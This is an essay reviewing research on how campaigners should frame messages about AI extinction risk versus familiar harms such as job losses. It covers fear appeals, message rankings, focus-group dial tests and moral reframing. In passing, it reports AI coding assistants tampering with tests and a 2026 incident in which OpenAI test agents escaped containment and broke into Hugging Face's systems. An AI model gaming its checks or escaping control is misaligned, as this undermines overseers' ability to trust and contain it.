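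Applying this research to AI requires some care, because 202 of the 248 samples concerned health. A person who fears a disease can get vaccinated, but nobody can do anything comparable to protect themselves from an AI that escapes human control, so the remedy has to be political. People need to believe both that a law or treaty would reduce the danger and that their own letter or vote could help bring it about. Many direct messages don't mention either. The CAIS statement, for instance, contains no advice on what anyone should do about the risk. If fear-appeal theory is right, a campaigner who finds that such a message doesn't work should try adding a remedy before removing the mention of danger.

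### Fear and hope about AI

One experiment has tested something close to this with AI. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who later posted a summary of her dissertation online, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth was a control. All three articles warned that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe, either because people misuse it or because it gets out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

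The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Trippenbach and colleagues predict that many people will defend themselves against such a message by dismissing it, which should have increased the share choosing 1.

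However, readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect on their estimates. It still raised support for a six-month pause on some AI development more than the other two did. In Johanna's analysis, people who felt more fear were more likely to support the pause, while those who felt more hope were less likely to.

Readers of all three articles supported a federal agency to regulate AI more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that hope works better than fear. People who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, as fear-appeal theory predicts, and the hopeful article seems to have encouraged that belief. Fear was also associated with more support. Advocates might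 therefore do best to frighten people and then give them good reason to think a law would work, though the mixed article, which comes closest to this, didn't clearly increase support more than the other two.

Readers of the fearful articles and readers of the hopeful ones were both slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks. People who turn away from a subject don't usually plan to discuss it, although these readers may not follow through.

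Johanna warns that she ran too many tests without firm hypotheses. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between them might explain the results. Because all three articles named the danger, the experiment can't show how direct framing compares with indirect framing. It shows that the effect of a direct message's tone depends on the outcome measured, and that a campaigner who wants a pause may need a different tone from one who wants an agency.

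### Underestimating exponential growth

Trippenbach and colleagues' second reason is that people are bad at imagining exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months will double ten times in five years and end up 1,024 times as large. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes that the same amount will be added every six months will expect it to be only 11 times as large. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment by Wagenaar and Sagaria on this kind of mistake, and a 2021 study by Schonger and Sele as evidence that even highly educated people who know about the bias make it.

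They argue that this matters because AI might help build better AI, which would speed up the next round of improvements. They think people who don't understand how such gains compound will dismiss *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, as unrealistic.

The bias may well be real, but it's a weak argument against mentioning extinction. It affects how soon people expect powerful AI, but someone can believe a machine much cleverer than people would be dangerous without having any view on when it will arrive. Elsey and Moss's respondents were more than twice as likely to take extinction seriously over 50 years as over 10. That may be partly because they underestimate how fast AI will improve, but anyone would expect a disaster to be more likely over a longer period.

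The bias should also affect messages about jobs, because a person who underestimates how quickly AI will improve will underestimate how many occupations it could soon take over. People can already see some job losses, which helps, but a speaker who wants them to prepare for much larger losses faces the same problem.

Some people may also reject a scenario of very fast progress because they think, for example, that AI companies will run short of electricity or data, or that research depends on slow physical experiments. To show that the bias is to blame, researchers would have to help one group with the arithmetic and see whether they became more worried than a group who got no help. Trippenbach and colleagues cite no such experiment. Meanwhile, a speaker can avoid the arithmetic by comparing what AI could do two years ago with what it can do today.

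### Does the danger have to feel personal?

Trippenbach and colleagues base their third reason on the self-reference effect, which they define as people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This effect suggests that people might forget an impersonal warning, but not that they will disbelieve it or refuse to listen.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' review provides better evidence. Frightening messages that stressed only how bad a harm was did not clearly change behaviour, but messages that also told people it could happen to them did. Speakers who warn of extinction tend to stress how bad it would be, perhaps assuming that "everyone" obviously includes the listener. One experiment in the review, by Powell in 1965, compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to the family was persuasive (0.84), the threat to the listener backfired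 (−0.52) and the threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01). With fewer than 30 men in each comparison, these results could easily be due to chance, but it would be worth repeating the experiment with warnings about AI.

A larger experiment tested whether stories about individuals make people more worried about AI. The researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short passage about one of several harms, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. For each harm, some participants read about a single victim and others read statistics about its scale. Concern about AI rose after every passage, but more after the stories about individuals. Participants also found those stories more vivid, which seems to explain the difference.

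None of these harms was human extinction or a loss of control over AI, so the study is better evidence about how to tell a story than about which danger to choose. But the most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only one set in an imagined future. The others came from news reports. If people could engage only with what they had experienced or read about in the news, the nerve agent story should have done worst.

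### A story about your own life

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, went further and made participants the main characters. Their program asks people about their circumstances, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem disrupts their lives. Each person continues the story for six or seven minutes, and a language model suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

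The researchers tested the program on two subjects, neither of which was AI risk. In the first experiment, some of the 1,007 American participants used the program to write a personal story about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut funds for training. In the second, which had 894 participants, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, other participants read an expert's story on the same subject or used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more the personal story changed people's answers than these alternatives did.

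| Subject | Compared with | How close the problem felt | Policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both problems feel closer by about the same amount, but they changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In both experiments, the program tended to have more effect on people who knew less about the subject. However, the researchers changed the attitude questions between experiments, so the comparison isn't exact. Trippenbach and colleagues are probably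 right that a distant risk feels closer when people can relate it to themselves, but it doesn't follow that people will want different policies.

Participants' comments show that concrete details made the stories easier to imagine but also gave people something to reject. The 14-month wait was the second most common reason people gave both for the story working and for it failing. One person found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and complaints like this made up over a third of the substantive criticisms in that experiment. Attitudes still shifted a good deal, so a message can work well on average even when some people find it far-fetched.

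The other drawback was that some people became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. About one in eight criticisms of the science story were of this kind. A campaigner who tells a moving story about one family still has to explain what caused the problem and what a government could do about it.

### Direct messages can be concrete

Trippenbach and colleagues often treat extinction as abstract and familiar harms as concrete. But whether a message names the catastrophe is a separate question from how specific and personal it is. These invented messages show all four combinations:

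| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Advanced AI poses an existential risk to humanity." | "Your daughter is eight. If companies build an AI they can't control, it could kill her and everyone in her class before they finish school." |
| Indirect | "AI will cause significant disruption in the labour market." | "On Monday your manager asks you to train the software. By Friday it has your job." |

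If a message like the one at the bottom right persuades more people than the one at the top left, we can't tell whether the subject or the style made the difference. Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking of messages, in which extinction came last, has the same problem unless the messages about extinction were as specific and personal as those about jobs. Researchers could find out which mattered by testing all four combinations of subject and style against a control group.

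A good concrete message about extinction is probably harder to write. A person who loses a job can describe what happened, and readers can look it up. A story about how AI kills everyone has to include events that haven't happened, and readers can doubt each one. Trippenbach and colleagues mention swarms of tiny machines that take people apart molecule by molecule, which is specific but unlike anything most people have experienced. The satellite stories involved more familiar things. Some participants said writing one made them realise how much they relied on satellites, for instance to pay by card.

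A speaker could make a warning of extinction concrete by taking most of the details from present-day AI, as Soares did at Harvard with the example of coding assistants that tamper with tests. People can check that behaviour, and programmers may have seen it themselves. The speaker can then warn of extinction without claiming to know exactly how an uncontrolled AI would kill people.

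## Do familiar harms work better, alone or as an opening?

A campaigner with room for one message has to choose between extinction and a more familiar harm. In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, put that choice to 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and colleagues take the result as confirmation of their case for leading with familiar harms.

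### Jobs at the top, extinction at the bottom

The researchers wrote 18 messages of about the same length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know what would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

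On average, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more inclined to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest.

This order doesn't quite fit the idea that people respond to what they know from their own lives. Most Americans have some experience of inequality or mental illness, and hardly any have experience of weapons of mass destruction, yet weapons ranked higher. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about international security probably helped. If so, a danger people know only from the news can work as well as one they have experienced.

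One of the three mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. Without it, the average would have been zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message could do the same to any theme, including existential risk. But jobs and children scored well in every style of message tested. For both themes, a plain statement of the risk worked better than an appeal to what other people think or a vivid story.

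### What a MaxDiff score can and can't show

Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest score is the number of times people choose a message as most compelling minus the number of times they choose it as least compelling. In the invented example below, 100 people each see the same four messages once. The last two columns give two possible results of a separate experiment, in which each message goes to a different group of 100 people. In a control group of 100 people who read no message, 10 sign a petition.

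| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | MaxDiff score | Signatures if all four messages help | Signatures if extinction backfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 | 20 | 12 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 | 18 | 11 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 | 15 | 10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −55 | 13 | 5 |

The extinction message scores −55 whether it gains three signatures compared with no message or loses five. MaxDiff can't distinguish the two cases because everyone in the survey reads messages, which leaves no group without one for comparison. The scores also have to add up to zero, because respondents pick a worst message each time they pick a best one. Even if all 18 of the real messages were excellent, some would have had negative scores.

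So the ranking doesn't conflict with the effect Hoes and Gilardi found when they compared extinction headlines with none. A ranking only compares messages with each other, so the one ranked last can still change minds, and the one ranked first can change very few if the others are weak.

Trippenbach and colleagues chose MaxDiff because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks. That makes sense for a campaigner who has already decided to send one of the 18 messages. But MaxDiff ranks messages even when people see little difference between them. In the same month, the research organisation Clearer Thinking asked 403 participants to rate 16 worries about AI instead of ranking them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood out, and the other worries clustered closely together. Forcing participants to choose would have produced a clear-looking order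 for those as well.

People were also predicting which message would make them act, and they are not always good at this. They would not all have been signing the same petition, either. Someone who finds the message about jobs compelling probably imagines a petition to protect jobs, which may not help a campaigner who wants companies to stop building superintelligence.

The fieldwork took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, before the AI incidents of summer 2026. The date matters because Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages are weak partly because they describe something without precedent. They concede that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced the public, but explain that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. By the same reasoning, a real case of AI escaping human control should make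 warnings about it more effective. Nobody has published a repeat of the test since the summer.

### Who preferred what

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Respondents aged 65 and over were the keenest on messages about jobs and children, although few of them were probably worried about their own careers. Women responded more than men to messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The sample was about 1,000 people, so the groups are small and the finer differences may be chance.

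To decide whom a campaign should approach, Trippenbach and colleagues went back to their June 2025 survey of five countries. Respondents had used 15 sliders to place themselves between pairs of opposing statements, and a clustering program sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. The researchers recommend two of these groups because their members worry about AI and are likely to vote and take other civic action. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" mostly have mid-level office jobs and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians" are somewhat older and better off and follow the news closely.

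A message about their own jobs suits the World Guardians poorly, because they don't think those jobs are especially vulnerable. They are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war, so they might be more open than most to a warning about humanity as a whole. The message test was a separate survey, so its ranking doesn't show how this group would react.

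### What does worry about jobs lead people to support?

A message about jobs can substitute for one about loss of control only if it wins support for rules that would also help against loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give some reason to doubt that it would. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw this as a political problem, and many felt it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

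*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) is the best test so far. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement in which a fictional politician said that automation and AI would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement about productivity and new jobs, or a balanced one combining both. The control group read no statement. The table shows the differences from the control group in percentage points.

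| Answer | Pessimistic statement | Balanced statement | Optimistic statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene on automation and AI | +6.7 | +4.0 | −2.6 |
| Gave job losses as an argument | +12.1 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Willing to sign a petition | No clear change | −3.5 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene to about 71%, from 64% in the control group. It didn't make people more willing to sign a petition on Change.org, even though one of the three petitions on offer made the same case as the statement. Readers of the balanced statement were more likely than the control group to want intervention, but less likely to want to sign a petition. Across all groups, 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again, and the groups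 no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people to pick the policies they liked from a list of nine, which included a minimum wage, universal income, training, a tax on firms that use robots, and stronger regulation of AI and social media. Nothing on the list was aimed at AI that nobody can control. Stronger regulation came closest, and the researchers counted it together with breaking up the big technology companies. Support for this pair rose slightly after the pessimistic statement and about as much after the optimistic one, so bringing up the subject seems to have had as much effect as alarming people about it. Readers of the two statements differed much more clearly over the robot tax, which is a policy about jobs.

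If worry about jobs mainly produces support for policies about jobs, substitute messages won't do much to prevent a catastrophe. In a more encouraging experiment, described by Battiston and colleagues, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected, and presumably increased, support for restricting the technology, for example through an automation tax or AI regulation, but didn't affect support for ordinary redistribution. If support for restrictions did increase, a substitute message might win support for regulating AI by showing people a machine doing their work, which a politician's general statement about the economy can't do.

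The two experiments also differ on whether the threat has to feel personal. In the three-country survey, the statements didn't make people think their own jobs were at greater risk, and if anything people became slightly more optimistic about their own prospects. The pessimistic statement still made them more likely to want intervention, apparently because they were thinking of other people's jobs.

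The statement also did little for people who already agreed with it. It made people more likely to mention job losses, but mostly those who had been optimistic about automation. This is a problem for anyone who chooses jobs as a subject because the public is already worried about them. Worried people have already heard the bad news, so the message mostly changes the minds of people who are unfamiliar with it.

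The survey might also show whether people's worry extended to a bigger danger. People could write two arguments for or against intervention, and a language model sorted these into eight categories, including job losses, security risks and "bad for humanity", which Battiston and colleagues merged into four for their main analysis. If readers of the pessimistic statement had become more likely to argue that AI was bad for humanity, that would be weak evidence that their worry had extended, because people can think AI is bad for humanity without expecting it to kill anyone.

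Other familiar harms raise the same difficulty. In an online experiment on AI's energy use by Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, and his colleagues, negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising the use of AI. Limiting a data center's electricity use might slow AI development a little, but it wouldn't require safety testing. The other subject that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend is children, but none of these experiments compared a message about children with no message.

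### Adverts in the 2026 campaigns

Political campaigns test messages to win votes, and messages that win votes may not help AI safety. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises experiments on more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026. The firm scored each video by how much it increased support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism scored higher than those on other topics.

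The firm's sample script claims that within five years AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs". It then offers an "American Stability Plan", under which anyone who loses a job to AI gets a new one, with income protected up to $250,000. The plan also guarantees health care and housing, and the corporations and billionaires who profit from AI pay for all of it. It contains nothing about how companies build or test AI, so even if the whole plan became law, a company could still train a dangerous model.

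It's also hard to tell what people liked about the script. A voter might fear for her job, or she might just like the idea of free health care. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a response from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis and is far above mainstream economic estimates. An advocate who copied the script would be starting with a familiar harm and an unfounded number. That could make it harder to persuade the same audience later that a warning of extinction isn't an exaggeration.

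Blue Rose Research found that 69% of Americans thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful to people, while 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. The sample script doesn't use this finding. The firm says that too many conversations about AI are about regulation and timelines, and that voters care more about who is looking out for them. That may be sound advice for a candidate, but for someone who wants regulation, it shows how a substitute message can succeed without serving the original purpose.

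In the same polling, 56% of respondents in March 2026 were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about them losing one in that time for any reason. Anyone concerned about the first should also be concerned about the second, so naming AI as the cause apparently brought to mind a worry that the general question didn't.

Some campaign advice does cover safety rules. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for candidates, connects AI with soaring prices, unemployment, energy bills and parents' worries about their children. It also tells candidates that Americans support safety testing, both for national security and to protect children and families. Testing is one of the few policies a candidate can defend on either ground, though national security and family safety call for different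 tests.

Messages about the rich and powerful did well in several campaign tests, even though inequality did poorly in the MaxDiff test. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that in January 2026 American voters judged statements about AI without knowing who had made them. One of the two most popular came from Senator Josh Hawley, who said that AI was working against the working man and installing a rich and powerful elite. In Britain, according to *UK Compass*, a promise to rein in the power of tech billionaires was the only message tested that appealed to voters for both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party. People who aren't moved by "inequality" may still dislike billionaires. The ranking of any theme, including extinction, therefore depends a good deal on its wording and the alternatives it is tested against.

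### From everyday harms to Hugging Face

The most detailed attempt to develop a bridging message is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, an American company that tests messages for businesses and political campaigners. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part, then discuss the script. Engagious ran one round of these groups on 28 and 29 July 2026 and another on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

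The researchers expected to have to start with AI problems that people already worried about, use the credibility this gave them to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. For the second step, the July script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

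For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of this, and many were horrified. People who might have dismissed a catastrophe as scaremongering now found it plausible, and this was true of both conservatives and liberals. The final script had four steps:

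1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centers, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as a sign of problems that are just emerging.
3. Future catastrophes, in which people use AI to do enormous harm or to control others, or AI itself becomes a threat to humans.
4. Specific rules that the government should introduce because companies aren't taking safety seriously.

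The July result suggests that a familiar opening isn't enough. Talking about everyday harms didn't make conservatives trust the speaker on catastrophe. They needed evidence about catastrophe itself, and most of them hadn't heard the evidence that persuaded them before. A warning from Musk, one of the best-known people in the world, was less persuasive than an incident at a company many Americans couldn't have named.

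The incident may also have led people to believe that an AI might do things its owner never wanted, which is the idea most obviously missing from a message about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues used the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, to explain the public reaction to chatbot suicides. It applies at least as well to the Hugging Face incident.

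Familiar harms can fail too, because a complaint about AI is a useful opening only if the audience shares it. In July the script said that AI was making people dumber. Participants who used AI didn't believe this was happening to them, although they worried about children's education. Engagious replaced the claim with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better.

### What else changed between July and August

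Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script by August, so the improvement that month may not be due to the real incident alone.

| Part of the script | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to take catastrophe seriously | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Effect of AI on people's minds | AI is making people dumber | AI is dehumanising |
| Likeness to science fiction | Not openly acknowledged | Openly acknowledged |

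The third change could matter as much as the first. A speaker who admits that all this sounds like a Hollywood film has already dealt with an obvious objection. August's participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and programmes, and Engagious thinks these gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films instead make an AI takeover seem like something from a superhero story. Perhaps a film makes a warning seem sillier when people have nothing else to compare it with, and more believable when something similar has just happened.

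Engagious didn't assign people at random to the two scripts, and it didn't report how many took part. Focus groups are normally small, so the August groups may have happened to be easier to persuade. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified participant can affect the rest. Nobody heard about the incident without first hearing about the everyday harms, or heard the steps in a different order. The four-step script may work because of its order, or because it contains a frightening true story that would work just as well in the opening sentence.

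The topline doesn't name the client, who probably wants safety rules, since the script argued for them and Engagious tested it alongside an "opposition" script full of optimistic claims. On its website, Engagious promises to develop winning messages and coach clients on what to say. That is a reasonable service, but its purpose is to improve a message until it works. Finding out whether bridging works better than direct framing would require writing an equally good direct message and testing it the same way.

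### Did people need the catastrophe at all?

Even in July, when many conservatives weren't convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, participants supported all six rules that Engagious proposed. As listed in the final script, the rules would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, require companies to report worrying incidents, require every company to have a way of switching off its AI in a crisis, strengthen controls on exporting AI chips, let states pass safety laws if Congress doesn't, and give citizens more say over data centers.

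This result supports substitute messages more than anything in the experiments on jobs does. The tests, the incident reports and the off switch would all help against a loss of control, and people didn't have to fear one to want them. But they may not have needed to hear about jobs or children either. Large majorities of Americans already tell pollsters they favour safety standards for AI, so participants might have supported the six rules as soon as someone listed them. No group heard only the list, so we can't say what either kind of message added.

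How speakers described the rules mattered, at least to conservatives. They distrust bureaucracy and were cool towards "more regulation", but they grudgingly accepted the specific measures. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

Naming the catastrophe probably matters more when a measure requires a sacrifice, as Baum's argument about giving up AI implies. Some of the conservative men already worried about one possible drawback of regulation, that nothing would restrain China's companies if the United States restrained its own. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. It would be hard to explain why the two countries needed one if the only danger anyone had mentioned was American unemployment.

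## What changes when a message starts from what the audience already believes?

Suppose a campaigner wants people like the conservative men in Engagious's groups to support a treaty on AI. She could choose a topic they care about, such as competition with China. She could argue from their values, for instance by saying that Americans, not machines, should run America. Or she could answer the doubt these men raised by explaining how inspectors would check that China's companies had stopped too.

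Experiments with messages about jobs and other familiar harms mostly test the choice of topic. A speaker can argue from values or answer objections without changing the topic, even when the first sentence names the catastrophe. For example, "A few companies are gambling with everyone's lives, and nobody gave them permission" is a direct message that appeals to fairness.

### Is extinction too far from what people think?

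The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out social judgment theory in 1961, and it gives a reason to start close to the audience's own view. They thought people sort the possible positions on an issue into those they accept, those they reject and those they don't feel strongly about. A message can draw people towards its position unless they already reject that position, in which case it seems even more extreme than it is and they ignore it or move further away. People reject more positions on issues that matter more to them personally.

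By this theory, a warning of extinction could backfire with people who care about AI and find the idea absurd. But a claim can be far from someone's view and still persuade them. In a 1966 experiment by Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko, students read an essay that recommended between zero and eight hours of sleep a night, depending on the version. The essay changed opinions most at three hours when it was attributed to a YMCA director, and at one hour when it was attributed to a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist. Recommending less sleep than that was less persuasive, but even three hours was probably far below what most students had believed they needed.

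The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the word "extinction" to put off most of the public. Few people have much at stake in their opinion of AI, and by September 2026 a majority of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that it would destroy humanity. For them, the CAIS statement is probably within the range of claims they accept. The claim that superintelligence will certainly kill everyone is further from what they believe, and they might consider it from a Nobel laureate but would dismiss it from an unknown campaigner.

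The experiments with direct messages fit this reading. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised average belief in the danger, and Johanna's fearful article reduced the number of people who called the risk extremely low. A minority may still have moved the other way, which an average would not show. Bochner and Insko also varied how extreme the claim was, which none of these experiments did.

### Arguing from the audience's values

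People mostly try to persuade their political opponents with arguments that would persuade themselves. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 American liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would win over conservatives, and offered those who succeeded a chance to win $50. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, and 34% contradicted such a value. Of 84 conservatives who tried to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values.

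Moral reframing means defending a position with the values of people who usually oppose it. The researchers took their list of values from moral foundations theory. In surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives put more on loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do. In one article, Feinberg and Willer argued for universal health care by saying that uninsured people spread disease and make the country unclean. In another, they argued that military spending helps poor people and minorities get ahead.

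The table shows how much more the target group supported each position after reading the reframed argument, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Position and target group | Reframed argument | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act, conservatives | Purity | Fairness argument | +0.38 |
| Universal health care, conservatives | Purity | Fairness argument | +0.26 (not significant) |
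| Military spending, liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority argument | +0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness argument | +0.58 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Loyalty | Article on the history of skiing | +0.52 |
| English as official language, liberals | Fairness | Article on the history of ties | +0.42 |

These are large effects for a single short article, but each experiment had only 258 to 306 participants. In the comparison with the skiing article, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 1.02. The "conservatives" were also fairly moderate. Feinberg and Willer estimated results for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. Because participants leaned liberal, that person scored only about 4.7 to 4.9 on a scale where 4 was moderate and 7 was very conservative.

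Conservatives who read the usual fairness argument for same-sex marriage responded much like those who read about skiing. The mismatched argument didn't persuade them, but it did no detectable harm. For an AI campaigner, appealing to the wrong value would then be a smaller risk than social judgment theory suggests.

Later attempts to use conservative values for environmental causes have mostly failed. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) tested messages based on loyalty, authority and purity with 705 Americans. None of them narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an environmental message without those values. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated an experiment from *Red, white, and blue enough to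 be green* (2016), where patriotic appeals had narrowed the gap, and found no such effect in either of two studies.

Defenders of moral reframing can say that these messages mentioned the right values without making a good case that the policy served them. In their review *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) suggest this as one reason for earlier inconsistent results. This explanation may be true, but if defenders blame every failure on a badly written message, no experiment can refute the theory.

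One recent success was a message about protecting America's natural wonders from pollution, which Feinberg and Willer helped to write. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 16 other ways of getting Americans to take public, political or financial action on climate change. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), the message persuaded Republicans to take financial action, such as donating. The most consistent approach overall, which appealed to no particular party's values, told people that collective action had worked before, could work again and would make them feel good.

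A speaker can also misjudge the audience's values. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) found in three experiments with 3,455 people that most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value worked modestly better, whatever their politics. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives. An advocate who gives every Republican a speech about patriotism may therefore do worse than one who first asks what matters to them.

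Moral arguments may also make people less willing to compromise. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, by Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, investigated this in three American experiments. According to the paper's full title, moral and non-moral arguments both persuaded people, but moral arguments made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, and non-moral arguments made them see it less that way. Less willingness to compromise would matter for a treaty between rival governments, because voters on both sides would have to accept a compromise.

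Moral reframing, a technique for bringing two hostile camps together, may be less necessary for AI than for same-sex marriage or climate change. In the Politico poll, majorities of both Harris and Trump voters already saw the danger.

### Climate change as health, security or jobs

Climate campaigners had the same argument over framing years before AI campaigners did. Like AI risk, climate change seems distant and abstract to many people, and no individual can prevent it alone. Some campaigners recommended talking about asthma, national security or green jobs instead.

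In an early test in December 2010, Teresa Myers and colleagues gave 1,127 Americans one of three articles about climate change, which stressed the risk to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make people feel hopeful. The security article seemed to anger some of those who already doubted climate change. But the researchers were measuring emotions, and feeling hopeful may not lead people to support policies such as a carbon tax.

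In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested different justifications for cutting greenhouse gases in two experiments with a total of 1,675 people. They used either the usual justification, which is the risks of climate change, or benefits to technology and jobs, health, or the community. They found that the alternatives didn't increase support for climate policy, and concluded that campaigners might as well keep talking mainly about climate risk.

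This result is evidence against the idea that a campaigner has to find a more familiar reason, but it doesn't show that the familiar reasons did worse. A campaigner who prefers to talk about health might be just as effective. The choice then depends on other things, such as whether the health argument would justify a policy strong enough to stop the warming.

Larger reviews suggest that no kind of climate message changes people's views very much. Jacob Rode and colleagues (2021) combined American experiments with about 76,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. They found no type of message that was reliably better than the others. Support for policies was harder to change than belief in climate change, so even a message that convinces people of the danger may not add much support for a law.

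Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a direct comparison of messages with more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Making the effects of climate change feel close increased belief the most, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but neither effect reached 3%. The effects were mostly limited to people who weren't already sceptical. Social judgment theory would predict this, but people who had already decided that climate change is a hoax may be harder to persuade by any method.

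Messages about AI could have larger effects than these climate messages, since people have heard about climate change for decades and many have made up their minds. Relative to the length of the scale, Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines shifted beliefs more than the average climate message did, but the shifts were still modest. The difference may shrink as AI becomes as familiar as climate change is now.

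### Listening before arguing

In deep canvassing, a campaigner knocks on a door, asks what the voter thinks and listens without judging the answer. The two exchange stories from their own lives before the canvasser makes an argument. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced Miami voters' prejudice against transgender people, compared with a control group that talked to a canvasser about recycling.

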